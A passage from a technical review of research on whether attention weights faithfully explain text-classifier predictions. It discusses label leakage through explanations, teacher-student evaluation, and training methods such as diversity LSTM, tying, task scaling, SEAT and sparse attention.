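On Diabetes, that explanation remains possible. The adversary trained at $\lambda=0.001$ had an F1 score of 0.690, below even that of the BiLSTM with uniform weights. It no longer closely matched the base model's predictions, so its attention was not a real alternative explanation of them. The adversary trained at $\lambda=0.0002$ matched the base model's F1 score, and its weights would have made a better test, but Wiegreffe and Pinter report the diagnostic only for $\lambda=0.001$. Even so, the weights from that adversary raised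 the word-level model's score from 0.404 with uniform weights to 0.503, so they carried some useful information.

On Anemia the adversary's weights worked as well as the base model's. Wiegreffe and Pinter say this is because most of the records are positive, and positive records in such tasks tend to contain a few telling words from which it is hard to shift attention. The adversary's weights therefore stayed closer to the base model's, with an average JSD of 0.576, compared with 0.615 on IMDb, 0.623 on SST and 0.646 on Diabetes.

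Small differences between these distances matter because the distances are close to the maximum. If an adversary moves part of the attention to words that the base model ignored and leaves the rest unchanged, a JSD of 0.576 means that 17 per cent of the attention stays in place. The distances for IMDb and Diabetes correspond to 11 per cent and 7 per cent. In an average anaemia record of 2,188 words, an informative word that kept 17 per cent of the attention would have more than 300 times the share it would get under uniform attention.

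The results at other values of $\lambda$ support this account. When Wiegreffe and Pinter raised $\lambda$ to 0.002, the JSD on Anemia reached 0.666, but the adversary's F1 score dropped from 0.938 to 0.895. Positive Diabetes records also contain words that indicate the label, but they make up only a fifth of that dataset. Because the adversary's loss is a sum over texts, shifting attention away from those words raises it only slightly, even though the F1 score on the positive class falls.

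### What a useful set of weights shows

The diagnostic measures whether the heavily weighted words help to predict the correct labels, not whether the BiLSTM used those words. The word-level model would probably do well on film reviews with weights taken from a dictionary of sentiment terms, although no classifier had based a decision on the dictionary. A measure of importance that is "not model-dependent" is useful for finding informative words, but a faithful explanation has to depend on the model it explains.

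In their conference poster, Wiegreffe and Pinter recommend the diagnostic for judging "token-output correlation", which describes it accurately. They also define faithful explainability as understanding the correlation between inputs and output. The diagnostic tests faithfulness under that definition, but not if a faithful explanation must reflect how a particular model reached its prediction.

Weights may fail the test and still be faithful. On IMDb, the word-level model performed worse with the adversary's weights than with uniform weights, although the adversary itself classified reviews as well as the base model did. The adversary probably attended to positions whose own words are uninformative but whose hidden states contain evidence from elsewhere in the review. If so, its weights correctly show which hidden states it used, but they fail in the word-level model because it has only the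 uninformative words at those positions.

Such weights would still mislead anyone who saw them in a heatmap, which would shade the uninformative words. The diagnostic is most useful to the defence of attention here. Jain and Wallace had treated the original and alternative heatmaps as equally good, but on SST and IMDb the words that the base model weights heavily are much more informative than those the adversary weights heavily. However, Wiegreffe and Pinter did not try the diagnostic on the weights from Jain and Wallace's search.

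### How weights can pass on the answer

The imposed weights come from a model that has read the whole text, including each test text, so they may tell the word-level model what that model concluded. Consider two short reviews made of the same five tokens:

- "good , not bad ." (positive)
- "bad , not good ." (negative)

A model that reads words in isolation cannot tell them apart. With uniform weights the two averages are identical, and with its own attention they are identical too, because each token gets the same weight in both reviews. A BiLSTM can distinguish them by word order. Suppose it gives 0.9 of its attention to the full stop in the positive review and 0.9 to the comma in the negative one, with 0.025 on each of the other tokens. The word-level model then only has to learn a token score of 4 for the full stop, −4 for the comma and 0 for everything else. The sums that go into its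 output function are

$$0.9(4)+0.025(-4)=3.5, \qquad 0.9(-4)+0.025(4)=-3.5,$$

which give probabilities of 0.97 and 0.03. The word-level model classifies both reviews correctly, yet punctuation has nothing to do with their sentiment. The BiLSTM worked out the answer and its weights passed it on in code.

A heatmap can look sensible and work in the same way. If the BiLSTM attends to "good" in the positive review and to "bad" in the negative one, the word-level model can learn scores of 4 and −4 for those words and produce the same probabilities. Again, the BiLSTM has taken word order into account before the simpler model receives the weights. The F1 score is the same in both cases, so it cannot be used to distinguish a sensible choice of words from a code.

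This objection has been published, though not against the 2019 diagnostic by name. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020) argue in *Evaluating Explanations* that explanations available at test time can leak the model's output, directly or indirectly. Their example is an explainer that highlights a full stop in positive texts and a comma in negative ones. They direct the criticism at *The Explanation Game* (Treviso and Martins, 2020), whose experiments have a similar design to the word-level diagnostic.

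Treviso and Martins treat an explanation as a message. A recurrent classifier with attention labels a text, an explainer selects a few of its words, and a simple linear model, the "layperson", receives those words without their order. The layperson has to reproduce the classifier's prediction, even when that prediction is wrong. This test is closer to explaining the model than a test against the correct labels would be. The table gives the percentage of predictions that the layperson recovered from messages of four to ten words.

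| How the explainer chose the words | SST | IMDb | AG News | Yelp | SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 69.4 | 67.3 | 92.4 | 58.3 | 75.8 |
| Largest gradient scores | 79.4 | 86.3 | 96.5 | 70.5 | 76.7 |
| Repeated erasure | 80.1 | 92.2 | 97.3 | 78.7 | 77.9 |
| Largest attention weights | 84.2 | 93.1 | 97.6 | 81.0 | 78.7 |

Attention has the highest figure on every dataset. The erasure method comes close on most of them, but it isn't independent of attention, because it repeatedly picks the word with the largest attention weight, blanks it and runs the classifier again. On SNLI the layperson also receives the whole hypothesis and recovers about 74 per cent of the predictions from that alone, so the differences between methods on that dataset are small.

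On IMDb and SNLI, the layperson's success rose at first as the explainer sent more words, then fell. Treviso and Martins note that a message containing the entire text holds no information about the classifier's behaviour. A short message therefore informs the layperson partly through which words the explainer selected, and that selection may already reflect the answer.

Treviso and Martins also trained an explainer and a layperson together to maximise the layperson's success. To discourage the two models from developing a private code, they barred common function words from the messages and hid the classifier's prediction from the explainer much of the time. On 200 test examples from SNLI, the machine layperson recovered 93.5 per cent of the predictions, but people who read the same words recovered only 58 per cent. A private code would explain this large gap. When attention chose the words,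 the figures were much closer (76.5 and 72 per cent). On IMDb, joint training left hardly any gap (98.5 and 96.8 per cent), but an explainer given the prediction can pick a word of praise for a positive one, whether or not the classifier relied on that word.

*Learning to Scaffold* (Fernandes, Treviso et al., 2022), a later paper that both researchers co-wrote, acknowledges that this kind of training sometimes produced explainers that leaked the label by selecting only punctuation or function words. Ordinary attention is less likely to develop such a code, because no layperson takes part in its training, but the diagnostic cannot rule this out.

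### Explanations as teaching material

Pruthi and colleagues avoid the leak by withholding explanations at test time. The *teacher* is the model being explained, and the *student* is a second model that learns to predict the teacher's outputs. During training, the student gets texts, the teacher's predictions and explanations of those predictions. At test time, it gets only new texts. An explanation method is good if students trained with it agree with the teacher more often than students trained without explanations.

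Pruthi and colleagues used a BERT classifier of IMDb reviews as the teacher and compared seven attribution methods, each of which marked 10 per cent of the tokens in a review. Students used the marks in one of two ways. Under attention regularisation, the student's training loss also penalised attention that differed from the marks. Under multitask learning, the student had to predict both the teacher's answer and which tokens were marked.

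The table gives the percentage of test reviews on which student and teacher agreed, with a column for each number of training reviews. Integrated gradients add up gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual text, and layer conductance applies a related calculation to the teacher's first encoder layer. The label code marks the opening tokens of a review for one class and the tokens just after them for the other.

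| Explanation | BERT, attention regularisation (1,000) | BERT, multitask (4,000) | BiLSTM with attention, attention regularisation (1,000) | BiLSTM without attention, multitask (4,000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 93.6 | 78.2 | 71.1 |
| Random tokens | 90.6 | 94.1 | 78.2 | 75.8 |
| Label code | 82.8 | 93.4 | 68.0 | 77.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 94.0 | 79.5 | 77.1 |
| Gradient size | 91.6 | 94.3 | 79.0 | 77.3 |
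| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 94.5 | 80.8 | 78.8 |
| Layer conductance | 92.3 | 94.1 | 81.7 | 79.5 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 96.0 | 81.1 | 78.1 |

Attention was the best method for BERT students, including a larger BERT, in every setting. For the recurrent students, the best three methods overall were attention, integrated gradients and layer conductance. Attention also did well under multitask learning, even for a student with no attention component. Pruthi and colleagues cite this result in response to the concern that attention regularisation favours explanations that are themselves attention weights.

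The last column supports that answer only weakly, however. Attention raised that student's agreement by 7 points, but random marks raised it by 4.7 and the label code by 6.3. The last two gains were not statistically significant, but they suggest that much of the improvement came from the extra training task rather than the content of the explanations. With 8,000 reviews, attention gave the best result for the same student, 88.3 per cent compared with 86.4 for random marks.

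The mistakes that students share with the teacher are better evidence that attention conveys something about the teacher itself. The teacher is right about 93.5 per cent of reviews, so a student that judged every review correctly would agree with it 93.5 per cent of the time. A student can agree more often only by sharing some of the teacher's mistakes. With 8,000 training reviews and multitask learning, BERT students agreed with the teacher on 94.9 per cent of reviews without explanations and 96.6 per cent with attention. If the teacher is equally accurate on the students' test reviews, the student with attention must share at least 3.1 of the 6.5 percentage points of mistakes, or nearly half, and the student without explanations at least 1.4, or about a fifth. Marks that merely pointed to sentiment words would not obviously have this effect.

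A method's teaching value can still differ from its faithfulness. Pruthi and colleagues also ranked the methods by how much the teacher's output changed when it received only the marked tokens, and when it received the text without them. LIME came first on both measures, although it had hardly helped the BERT students. Attention came third on the first measure and second on the other. Both measures use texts with words removed, which the teacher was not trained on. LIME builds its explanations from similar texts, so the measures may favour it. But they test the teacher directly, whereas the student's progress also depends on what is easy for it to learn.

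Human students did not benefit. Pruthi and colleagues gave each of 30 crowdworkers 40 reviews with explanations and asked them to guess the teacher's output on 20 others. They chose the reviews so that the teacher had misclassified half of them. Workers shown attention guessed correctly 69 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for those shown LIME and 75 per cent for those shown random marks. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with ten workers per method, the study could have detected only a large effect.

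### Choosing attention heads by how well they teach

For a transformer, "the attention explanation" depends on how one combines the heads. Fernandes and colleagues learn the combination from the students' results. For each head $h$, they average its attention scores over all positions, before the softmax, to get a vector $\mathbf{s}^h$ with one number per token. The explanation is

$$\mathbf{e}=\text{softmax}\Big(\sum_h c_h\,\mathbf{s}^h\Big),$$

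where the coefficients $c_h$ are non-negative and sum to one. Training alternates between two updates. The student first takes a step towards matching the teacher's predictions and explanations. The coefficients then change in the direction that makes the student predict the teacher better on other examples, for which it gets no explanations. The teacher itself never changes.

Fernandes and colleagues tested the method on film reviews, on images from CIFAR-100 (a set with 100 classes), and on estimating translation quality. The table gives the median result for five students, measured as percentage agreement with the teacher on the first two tasks and as correlation with the teacher's scores on the third.

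| Explanation | IMDb (1,000 examples) | CIFAR-100 (4,500) | Translation quality (4,200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.4 | 84.0 | 0.77 |
| Integrated gradients | 81.8 | 83.4 | 0.71 |
| Gradient size | 83.0 | 84.0 | 0.85 |
| Attention, mean of all heads | 85.7 | 84.8 | 0.82 |
| Attention, mean of last layer | 83.2 | 84.7 | 0.77 |
| Attention, learned combination | 92.6 | 85.4 | 0.86 |

The learned combination performed much better on film reviews and slightly better on the other tasks. With only 500 reviews, it reached 91.5 per cent, compared with 83 per cent for the mean of all heads. It used a small subset of the heads, and their positions in the network differed between tasks. A researcher who displays the last layer's attention by habit may therefore be displaying the wrong heads. The coefficients are the same for every text, so they can do little to encode the answers to individual texts.

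The comparison with gradients is less secure. Integrated gradients helped the students of Pruthi and colleagues but mostly hurt those of Fernandes and colleagues, possibly because the latter always matched the teacher's explanation, whatever its type, to the student's attention, which suits attention explanations. The results also depend on how the method makes the coefficients non-negative and sum to one. Fernandes and colleagues used sparsemax, which sets many of them to exactly zero. When they used a softmax instead, the learned combination's correlation on translation quality fell from 0.86 to 0.74, below the 0.77 that students reached without explanations. Fernandes and colleagues advise caution about judging explanations only by how well they help someone predict a model.

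## Encoders and training methods that make attention more faithful

The word-level classifier in Wiegreffe and Pinter's diagnostic cannot mix words, because it has no recurrent encoder. Jain and Wallace had measured attention in a very similar model. Their averaging encoder passes each word's embedding through one linear layer and sets negative values to zero, so the hidden state $\mathbf{h}_t$ depends on the word at position $t$ and on nothing else. The table compares it with the BiLSTM on the average Kendall correlation between attention weights and gradient scores. (The BiLSTM figures differ somewhat between versions of the paper, and these come from the revised one.)

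| Dataset | BiLSTM | Averaging encoder |
|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.40 / 0.38 | 0.69 / 0.69 |
| IMDB | 0.37 / 0.37 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| ADR Tweets | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.71 / 0.71 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 0.08 / 0.13 | 0.65 / 0.66 |
| AG News | 0.42 / 0.35 | 0.77 / 0.75 |
| Diabetes | 0.47 / 0.38 | 0.68 / 0.68 |
| Anemia | 0.42 / 0.43 | 0.81 / 0.81 |
| CNN | 0.20 | 0.48 |
| bAbI, one / two / three facts | 0.23 / 0.17 / 0.30 | 0.66 / 0.84 / 0.76 |
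| SNLI | 0.36 / 0.42 / 0.40 | 0.54 / 0.59 / 0.53 |

The correlation between attention and gradients is higher on every dataset. For negative sentences in SST, they order about 85 per cent of word pairs the same way, up from 70 per cent. Attention's correlation with leave-one-out scores also rises, by about 0.375 on average.

### Why mixing words weakens the heatmap

Jain and Wallace suspect that the BiLSTM's mixing of words is to blame, and the gradient score shows how it would lower the correlation. Let $s_k$ again be the token score at position $k$ and $z=\sum_k\alpha_k s_k$ the number that goes into the output function. With the attention weights frozen, a small change in the embedding $\mathbf{x}_t$ changes $z$ at the rate

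$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}=\sum_k \alpha_k\,\frac{\partial s_k}{\partial \mathbf{x}_t}.$$

In the averaging encoder, only the token score at position $t$ depends on $\mathbf{x}_t$, so the sum reduces to $\alpha_t\,\partial s_t/\partial\mathbf{x}_t$, the token score's gradient multiplied by its attention weight. In a BiLSTM, every term can contribute. Suppose a text has two words with weights of 0.1 and 0.9, and a small change to the first word changes its own token score at a rate of 2 and the second word's at a rate of 3. The first word's gradient is 0.1 × 2 + 0.9 × 3, or 2.9. If the second word affects only its own token score, at a rate of 1, its gradient is 0.9. In the heatmap, the second word is shaded nine times as heavily as the first, although the output is about three times as sensitive to the first.

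Leave-one-out scores work similarly. When someone deletes word $t$ from a single text, the averaging encoder leaves the other hidden states alone and the softmax rescales their weights, so $z$ changes by

$$\frac{\alpha_t}{1-\alpha_t}\,(z-s_t).$$

In the earlier three-word text, the token scores are 3, 3 and −1, the weights are 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and $z$ is 2.6. Deleting the first word lowers $z$ by 1.6, deleting the second lowers it by 0.04, and deleting the third raises it by 0.4. A word has more influence when its weight is larger and when its token score is further from the average.

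Part of the higher correlation therefore comes from the encoder's arithmetic. Even untrained attention weights would tend to correlate with the gradients in an averaging encoder, and Jain and Wallace say to expect good agreement there. So the table does not show that training finds better weights for this encoder. It does support readers' assumption that the weight on a word in a heatmap controls how much that word can affect the output.

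The averaging encoder performs about as well as the BiLSTM on classification but much worse on question answering, so the figure of 0.84 for bAbI questions that need two facts comes from a model poorly suited to the task. Researchers have since tried to make the attention of encoders that read in context behave more like that of a word-by-word model.

### Spreading the hidden states apart

Mohankumar, Nema and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Transparent and Explainable Attention Models*, trace the problem to hidden states that are too alike. If they all point in nearly the same direction, any weighted average of them points that way too, and the weights make little difference. The researchers measure this with conicity, the average cosine similarity between each hidden state and the mean of them all:

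$$\text{conicity}(\mathbf{h}_1,\dots,\mathbf{h}_n)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t}\cos(\mathbf{h}_t,\bar{\mathbf{h}}),\qquad \bar{\mathbf{h}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_t\mathbf{h}_t.$$

For example, a two-word text might have hidden states (3, 1) and (3, −1). Their mean is (3, 0), and the cosine between each state and the mean is $3/\sqrt{10}$, so the conicity is 0.95. A second text with hidden states (1, 3) and (1, −3) has mean (1, 0) and conicity $1/\sqrt{10}$, or 0.32. Suppose the output layer is $\boldsymbol{\theta}=(1,1)$ and the attention weights are 0.9 and 0.1 in both texts. Swapping the weights in the first text lowers $z$ from 3.8 to 2.2, and the probability only from 0.98 to 0.90. In the second text, the swap lowers $z$ from 3.4 to −1.4 and the probability from 0.97 to 0.20.

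The output layer matters too. With $\boldsymbol{\theta}=(0,2)$, the token scores in the first text are 2 and −2, and swapping the attention weights changes the probability from 0.83 to 0.17 despite the high conicity. With $\boldsymbol{\theta}=(2,0)$, both token scores in the second text are 2, so changing the attention weights has no effect. The effect of the weights therefore depends on how much the token scores differ, which conicity measures only indirectly.

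Mohankumar and colleagues found conicities between 0.43 and 0.77 in an ordinary one-directional LSTM. Vectors with random directions would have conicities between 0.02 and 0.30, depending on the dataset. The random values are lower for long texts because $n$ perpendicular vectors of equal length have a conicity of $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.23 for a 19-word sentence and 0.02 for a hospital record of 1,858 words.

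They tried two remedies. The orthogonal LSTM changes the encoder itself. After computing a provisional hidden state $\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t$, it subtracts the part that points in the same direction as the sum $\mathbf{m}_t$ of all earlier hidden states:

$$\mathbf{h}_t=\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t-\frac{\hat{\mathbf{h}}_t\cdot\mathbf{m}_t}{\mathbf{m}_t\cdot\mathbf{m}_t}\,\mathbf{m}_t.$$

The diversity LSTM keeps the usual encoder but adds $\lambda$ times the conicity to the training loss, with $\lambda$ set to 0.5 for most datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent for each model and for a word-by-word model with attention. The last two columns give the Pearson correlation between attention weights and gradients. Unlike Kendall's tau, the Pearson correlation accounts for the size of the values.

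| Dataset | LSTM | Diversity | Orthogonal | Word by word | Conicity, LSTM | Conicity, diversity | Correlation, LSTM | Correlation, diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 81.79 | 79.95 | 80.05 | 80.05 | 0.68 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 0.83 |
| IMDB | 89.49 | 88.54 | 88.71 | 88.29 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| Yelp | 95.60 | 95.40 | 96.00 | 92.85 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.79 |
| Amazon reviews | 93.73 | 92.90 | 93.04 | 87.88 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.43 | 0.77 |
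| Diabetes | 92.31 | 91.99 | 87.05 | 85.39 | 0.61 | 0.08 | 0.65 | 0.76 |
| SNLI | 78.23 | 76.96 | 76.46 | 75.35 | 0.56 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| Quora (are two questions paraphrases) | 78.74 | 78.40 | 78.61 | 77.78 | 0.59 | 0.04 | 0.19 | 0.58 |
| bAbI, one fact | 99.10 | 100.00 | 99.90 | 42.00 | 0.56 | 0.07 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| bAbI, two facts | 40.10 | 40.20 | 56.10 | 33.20 | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.70 |
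| CNN | 63.07 | 58.19 | 54.30 | 37.40 | 0.45 | 0.06 | 0.58 | 0.75 |

Diversity training brought attention closer to the gradients on every dataset except SNLI, where the correlation fell from 0.58 to 0.51. The correlation with integrated gradients also fell on SNLI, from 0.38 to 0.26. The ordinary LSTM's correlation on SST was 0.71, far above the Kendall figures from 2019. Mohankumar and colleagues avoided Kendall's tau because of the concern Jain had raised about unimportant words. Some of the disagreement that Jain and Wallace found may therefore come from words that hardly matter, though the two experiments also used different encoders.

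Shuffling the attention weights changed the output of both modified models significantly, but on several datasets it had little effect on the ordinary LSTM. Mohankumar and colleagues also repeated Serrano and Smith's erasure test, and the modified models generally changed their decision after far fewer removals than the ordinary LSTM. Paraphrase detection took more removals, which they attributed to the need to read the whole sentence. In question answering, even the ordinary LSTM changed its answer after few removals, because it attended to the answer itself.

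Another test measured how much attention falls on words that are sufficient for the prediction. Mohankumar and colleagues trained a separate generator to pick a short extract from each text, rewarding it when the classifier gave the right label from the extract alone and penalising it for length. On SST, the share of attention on the extract rose from 35 per cent in the ordinary LSTM to 62 per cent in the diversity LSTM, although the extract was shorter. The result for the Amazon reviews is weaker, because the share rose only from 35 to 40 per cent while the extract grew from 16 to 24 per cent of the text, so attention was less concentrated on the extract relative to its length.

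Diversity training also cut the attention on punctuation in Yelp reviews from 28.6 to 3.1 per cent, and human raters preferred the resulting heatmaps. Both results concern plausibility. The shuffling and erasure tests are better evidence of faithfulness because they measure how the model's output changes.

The main drawback is lower accuracy on the CNN task, where the diversity LSTM lost 5 points and the orthogonal LSTM nearly 9. On SST, neither modified model was more accurate than the word-by-word model, whose attention is already easier to interpret. The modified models are most useful where context improves accuracy, as it does for Yelp, the Amazon reviews and bAbI.

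### Keeping each hidden state close to its own word

Hidden states can differ from one another and still say little about the words at their positions. Tutek and Šnajder address this link directly. A classifier's training loss rewards only the right label, so nothing encourages the hidden state at "movie" to retain information about "movie". They tried several ways of making a BiLSTM retain it. The simplest joins the word's embedding to the hidden state. Tying instead adds a penalty for the distance between the two:

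$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{tying}}=\frac{\delta}{n}\sum_{t}\lVert\mathbf{h}_t-\mathbf{x}_t\rVert^2,$$

where $\delta$ sets the strength of the penalty. A further method hides 15 per cent of the words and trains the encoder to predict them, alongside the classification task.

Tutek and Šnajder then shuffled the trained attention weights and measured the drop in F1 score. They also computed what the model would predict if all its attention were on a single word, and averaged the probability of the correct class over all the words in correctly classified texts. If this average is close to the final prediction, attending to most words alone gives about the same prediction, so the weights matter little. An average near 0.5 means most words are neutral. The table gives results for additive attention, with F1 scores in per cent and drops in points, averaged over five runs.

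| Dataset | F1: base / tying / hidden words | Drop after shuffling: base / tying / hidden words | Single-word probability: base / tying / hidden words |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 84.2 / 83.5 / 82.8 | 5.0 / 18.0 / 15.6 | 0.71 / 0.59 / 0.63 |
| AG News | 95.9 / 95.0 / 95.2 | 3.9 / 14.6 / 6.6 | 0.89 / 0.62 / 0.70 |
| 20 Newsgroups | 90.9 / 91.4 / 91.5 | 14.1 / 43.2 / 66.0 | 0.81 / 0.58 / 0.51 |
| IMDB | 88.3 / 87.1 / 87.5 | 13.4 / 43.3 / 26.5 | 0.63 / 0.53 / 0.56 |
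| Anemia | 92.4 / 91.3 / 89.7 | 22.4 / 27.6 / 37.7 | 0.57 / 0.53 / 0.52 |

On AG News, the base model gives the correct class an average probability of 0.89 from a single word, which is close to the earlier case of an encoder that spreads the evidence evenly. Tying lowers this probability to 0.62 and reduces the F1 score by 0.9 points. It also raises the mutual information between embeddings and hidden states from 1.94 to 4.08, so a hidden state carries much more information about its own word. Joining the embedding to the hidden state had little effect on most datasets, probably because the output layer can still use the hidden state, which mixes information from different words.

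The size of the drops may overstate how much the model's output changed. With dot-product attention and tying, uniform weights reduced the F1 score on Anemia from 91.0 to zero, meaning the model correctly identified no positive records. When most words are neutral, a uniform average of a long text lies close to the decision boundary, and a slight bias can put every text in the same class, so a fairly small change in the output can reduce F1 to zero.

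Tutek and Šnajder treat this sensitivity as an argument for interpretability, because fewer alternative sets of weights can then produce the same prediction. The tests show that the output depends on the weights, and the mutual information indicates a closer link between weights and words, but neither measures how much each word influences the output. Tutek and Šnajder also define a faithful heatmap as one that puts most weight on words a human reader would consider relevant, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness.

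Preliminary tests with more layers are less encouraging. In a three-layer LSTM without a remedy, shuffling the weights lowered the score on IMDB by only 1.4 points, compared with 13.4 for a single layer, and did not lower it on 20 Newsgroups. The effect of tying on IMDB halved to 21.3 points, and the effect of predicting hidden words varied erratically. More layers mean more mixing, so the base model's result fits Jain and Wallace's explanation.

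### Scaling attention by a score for each word

Chrysostomou and Aletras (2021), in *Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification*, leave the encoder alone and change the weighted average. They multiply each term by a score $r$ that depends only on the word and not on its context:

$$\mathbf{h}_\alpha=\sum_t \alpha_t\,r(x_t)\,\mathbf{h}_t.$$

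In the simplest version, the model learns one number $u$ for each word in the vocabulary, and $r$ is $u$ times the sum of the entries in that word's embedding. A second version learns a separate number for every entry, and a third passes the scaled embedding through a small convolutional network. The idea comes from bag-of-words models, which are easy to interpret because they give each word a single fixed weight.

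They tested all three on five classification datasets, with two forms of attention and five encoders: LSTM, GRU (a simpler recurrent network), convolutional, one that processes each word separately, and BERT with an attention layer on top. Their tests delete words from the text instead of changing the attention weights. One measures how often deleting the highest-ranked word changes the decision. The other measures how much of the text must be deleted, starting with the highest-ranked words, before the decision changes.

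The results depend heavily on how one ranks the words. Chrysostomou and Aletras ranked them by attention weight, by the gradient of the predicted class with respect to that weight, and by the product of the two. The table compares ordinary attention with the simplest form of scaling, averaged over encoders and datasets.

| Ranking | Form of attention | Decisions changed by deleting the top word, per cent | Share of text deleted before the decision changes |
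|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | additive | 8.4 → 7.3 | 0.44 → 0.39 |
| Weight | dot product | 5.4 → 4.3 | 0.60 → 0.52 |
| Gradient | additive | 8.2 → 10.2 | 0.36 → 0.21 |
| Gradient | dot product | 6.9 → 10.9 | 0.42 → 0.22 |
| Weight × gradient | additive | 11.7 → 14.0 | 0.32 → 0.17 |
| Weight × gradient | dot product | 8.2 → 11.8 | 0.41 → 0.21 |

For the raw weights, which an ordinary heatmap displays, scaling made the top word slightly less decisive and reduced the share of deleted text only modestly. The gains were large when the ranking used the gradient. The formula suggests that this is because the model multiplies each term by $r$, so the attention weight only partly determines a position's contribution. Suppose that "the" has a weight of 0.5 and an $r$ of 0.1, while "dreadful" has a weight of 0.2 and an $r$ of 5. Their hidden states enter the sum multiplied by 0.05 and 1 respectively,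 but the heatmap shades "the" more heavily.

In a two-class model, the gradient with respect to $\alpha_t$ is proportional to $r(x_t)\,\boldsymbol{\theta}\cdot\mathbf{h}_t$, so multiplying the gradient by the weight $\alpha_t$ gives the position's contribution to $z$, up to a common factor. The results therefore support displaying contributions instead of weights, even for ordinary attention, where ranking by this product was the best of the three rankings on both tests.

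The choice of encoder mattered as well. Ranking by raw weights without scaling meant deleting 41 per cent of the text in the word-by-word model and 45 per cent in the convolutional one, but 56 to 59 per cent in the LSTM, GRU and BERT. The product ranking with scaling almost closed this gap, requiring 15 to 20 per cent for every encoder except BERT, which still needed 29 per cent. Predictive performance stayed about the same, although BERT lost a point or two on some datasets. On the anaemia records, the average number of words that had to be deleted fell from 220 to 44.

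Chrysostomou and Aletras also report that scaled attention, ranked by the product, beat leave-one-out scores, integrated gradients and another gradient method in 40 of 50 comparisons. But in these comparisons they applied the other methods to models without scaling. If a scaled model changes its decision more readily whatever one deletes, some of the advantage comes from the model, not the explanation. Scaling usually improved the other methods too, which is some evidence that this happens.

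### Stability as a training goal

Ordinary attention can change sharply between random seeds and after small changes to a text. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *SEAT*, regard this instability as the obstacle to faithfulness. They propose to replace the trained attention $\alpha$ with new weights $\tilde\alpha$ that satisfy three conditions for every text:

$$D(\hat y_{\tilde\alpha},\hat y_{\alpha})\le\gamma,\qquad V_k(\tilde\alpha,\alpha)\ge\beta,\qquad D(\hat y_{\tilde\alpha},\hat y_{\tilde\alpha+\delta})\le\varepsilon\ \text{ whenever } \lVert\delta\rVert\le R.$$

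$D$ measures the difference between predictions, and $V_k$ is the share of the $k$ most heavily weighted positions that the two sets of weights have in common. The new weights must give nearly the same prediction as the old ones, agree with them on the most important words, and keep giving that prediction under a small disturbance $\delta$. Training alternates between finding the disturbance that changes the prediction most and adjusting the weights to reduce its effect. Because gradients cannot pass through an overlap count, the loss instead uses the differences in weight at the top $k$ positions, with $k$ set to 7.

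Hu and colleagues compared the result with ordinary attention and five other training methods. After they replaced one word with a close synonym in SST sentences, the JSD between BERT's attention weights before and after the change was 0.315 with ordinary attention and about 0.000002 with SEAT, while the F1 score fell only from 0.912 to 0.907. Adding slight noise to a word's embedding gave similar results. With noise ten times as large, however, SEAT only halved the BiLSTM's divergence on SST, from 0.059 to 0.028. (Several printed values for changes in prediction are above 1, which a TVD cannot exceed, so only their direction is informative.)

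As with parameter averaging, consistency alone is not evidence of faithfulness. Hu and colleagues also removed the highest-weighted words, and in a separate test kept only those words. SEAT did better than ordinary attention in both tests, which is more relevant to faithfulness. The agreement between old and new weights is weaker evidence, because if the original attention gave high weight to words the model did not rely on, the second condition requires the new attention to do the same.

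The third condition conflicts with the other work on this question. Jain and Wallace counted it against attention when predictions stayed the same under altered weights, and Tutek and Šnajder trained models to avoid this, whereas Hu and colleagues reward it. Both demands can be reasonable if the change in weights is small, because a good explanation should tolerate a slight adjustment but not the transfer of all the attention to another word. However, Hu and colleagues say that $R$ should be as large as possible. Two sets of attention weights are never more than $\sqrt{2}$ apart in Euclidean distance, so a model with $R = \sqrt{2}$ and $\varepsilon = 0$ would give the same prediction under any weights, and its attention would explain nothing.

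### Sparse attention

Softmax gives every position some weight, which can make a heatmap hard to read. Sparse alternatives set many weights to exactly zero. Sparsemax, for example, chooses the set of weights closest to the attention scores. For the five-word text with scores of 0, 0, 3, 0 and 1, softmax gave "waste" a weight of 0.778, while sparsemax gives it 1 and every other word 0. Some researchers have claimed that sparse heatmaps are more interpretable because they single out the influential words.

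A zero weight removes a hidden state from the average, but in a BiLSTM the word at that position can still affect the prediction through other hidden states. In *Is Sparse Attention more Interpretable?*, Meister, Lazov and colleagues (2021) tested whether sparsity makes attention easier to interpret on three text classification tasks. They found only a weak relationship between words and the hidden states at the same positions, whether attention was sparse or not. They also found no other plausible way to get from sparse weights to a short list of influential words. They concluded that sparsity may even make attention less plausible as a tool for understanding a model. One possible reason is that the encoder has to pack more of the text into the few hidden states with nonzero weights, though the weak relationship between words and hidden states does not by itself establish this.

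The case for sparsity is stronger in a transformer, where attention also moves information between positions. Setting a weight to zero blocks one direct path in one layer, and if most paths are blocked, a researcher can trace which tokens could have influenced which. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) illustrates this with small four-layer transformers that add two-digit numbers. An ordinary model and a sparse one both predict the sum correctly. The ordinary model's attention is widely dispersed, but the sparse model attends first to the two digits it has to add and then, if there is one, to the carry. This is a toy task with a known method of solution, so it provides limited evidence about tasks involving sentiment or medical records.

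Researchers have applied the same kind of training to language models. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) notes that the method requires fine-tuning a trained model. The sparse patterns describe the fine-tuned model, which may compute its predictions differently from the original. Diversity training, tying and task scaling have the same limitation. Each can produce a model with more informative attention, but an organisation that wants to explain a model already in use would have to replace that model.

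### Rationales that are faithful by construction

Every method so far leaves the whole text available to the encoder. In their 2019 paper, Jain and Wallace mentioned a different approach, in which a model selects a modest part of the input and discards the rest, so that the selected words are "by construction responsible for model output". They took up this idea with Wiegreffe and Pinter, from the other side of the dispute, in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020).

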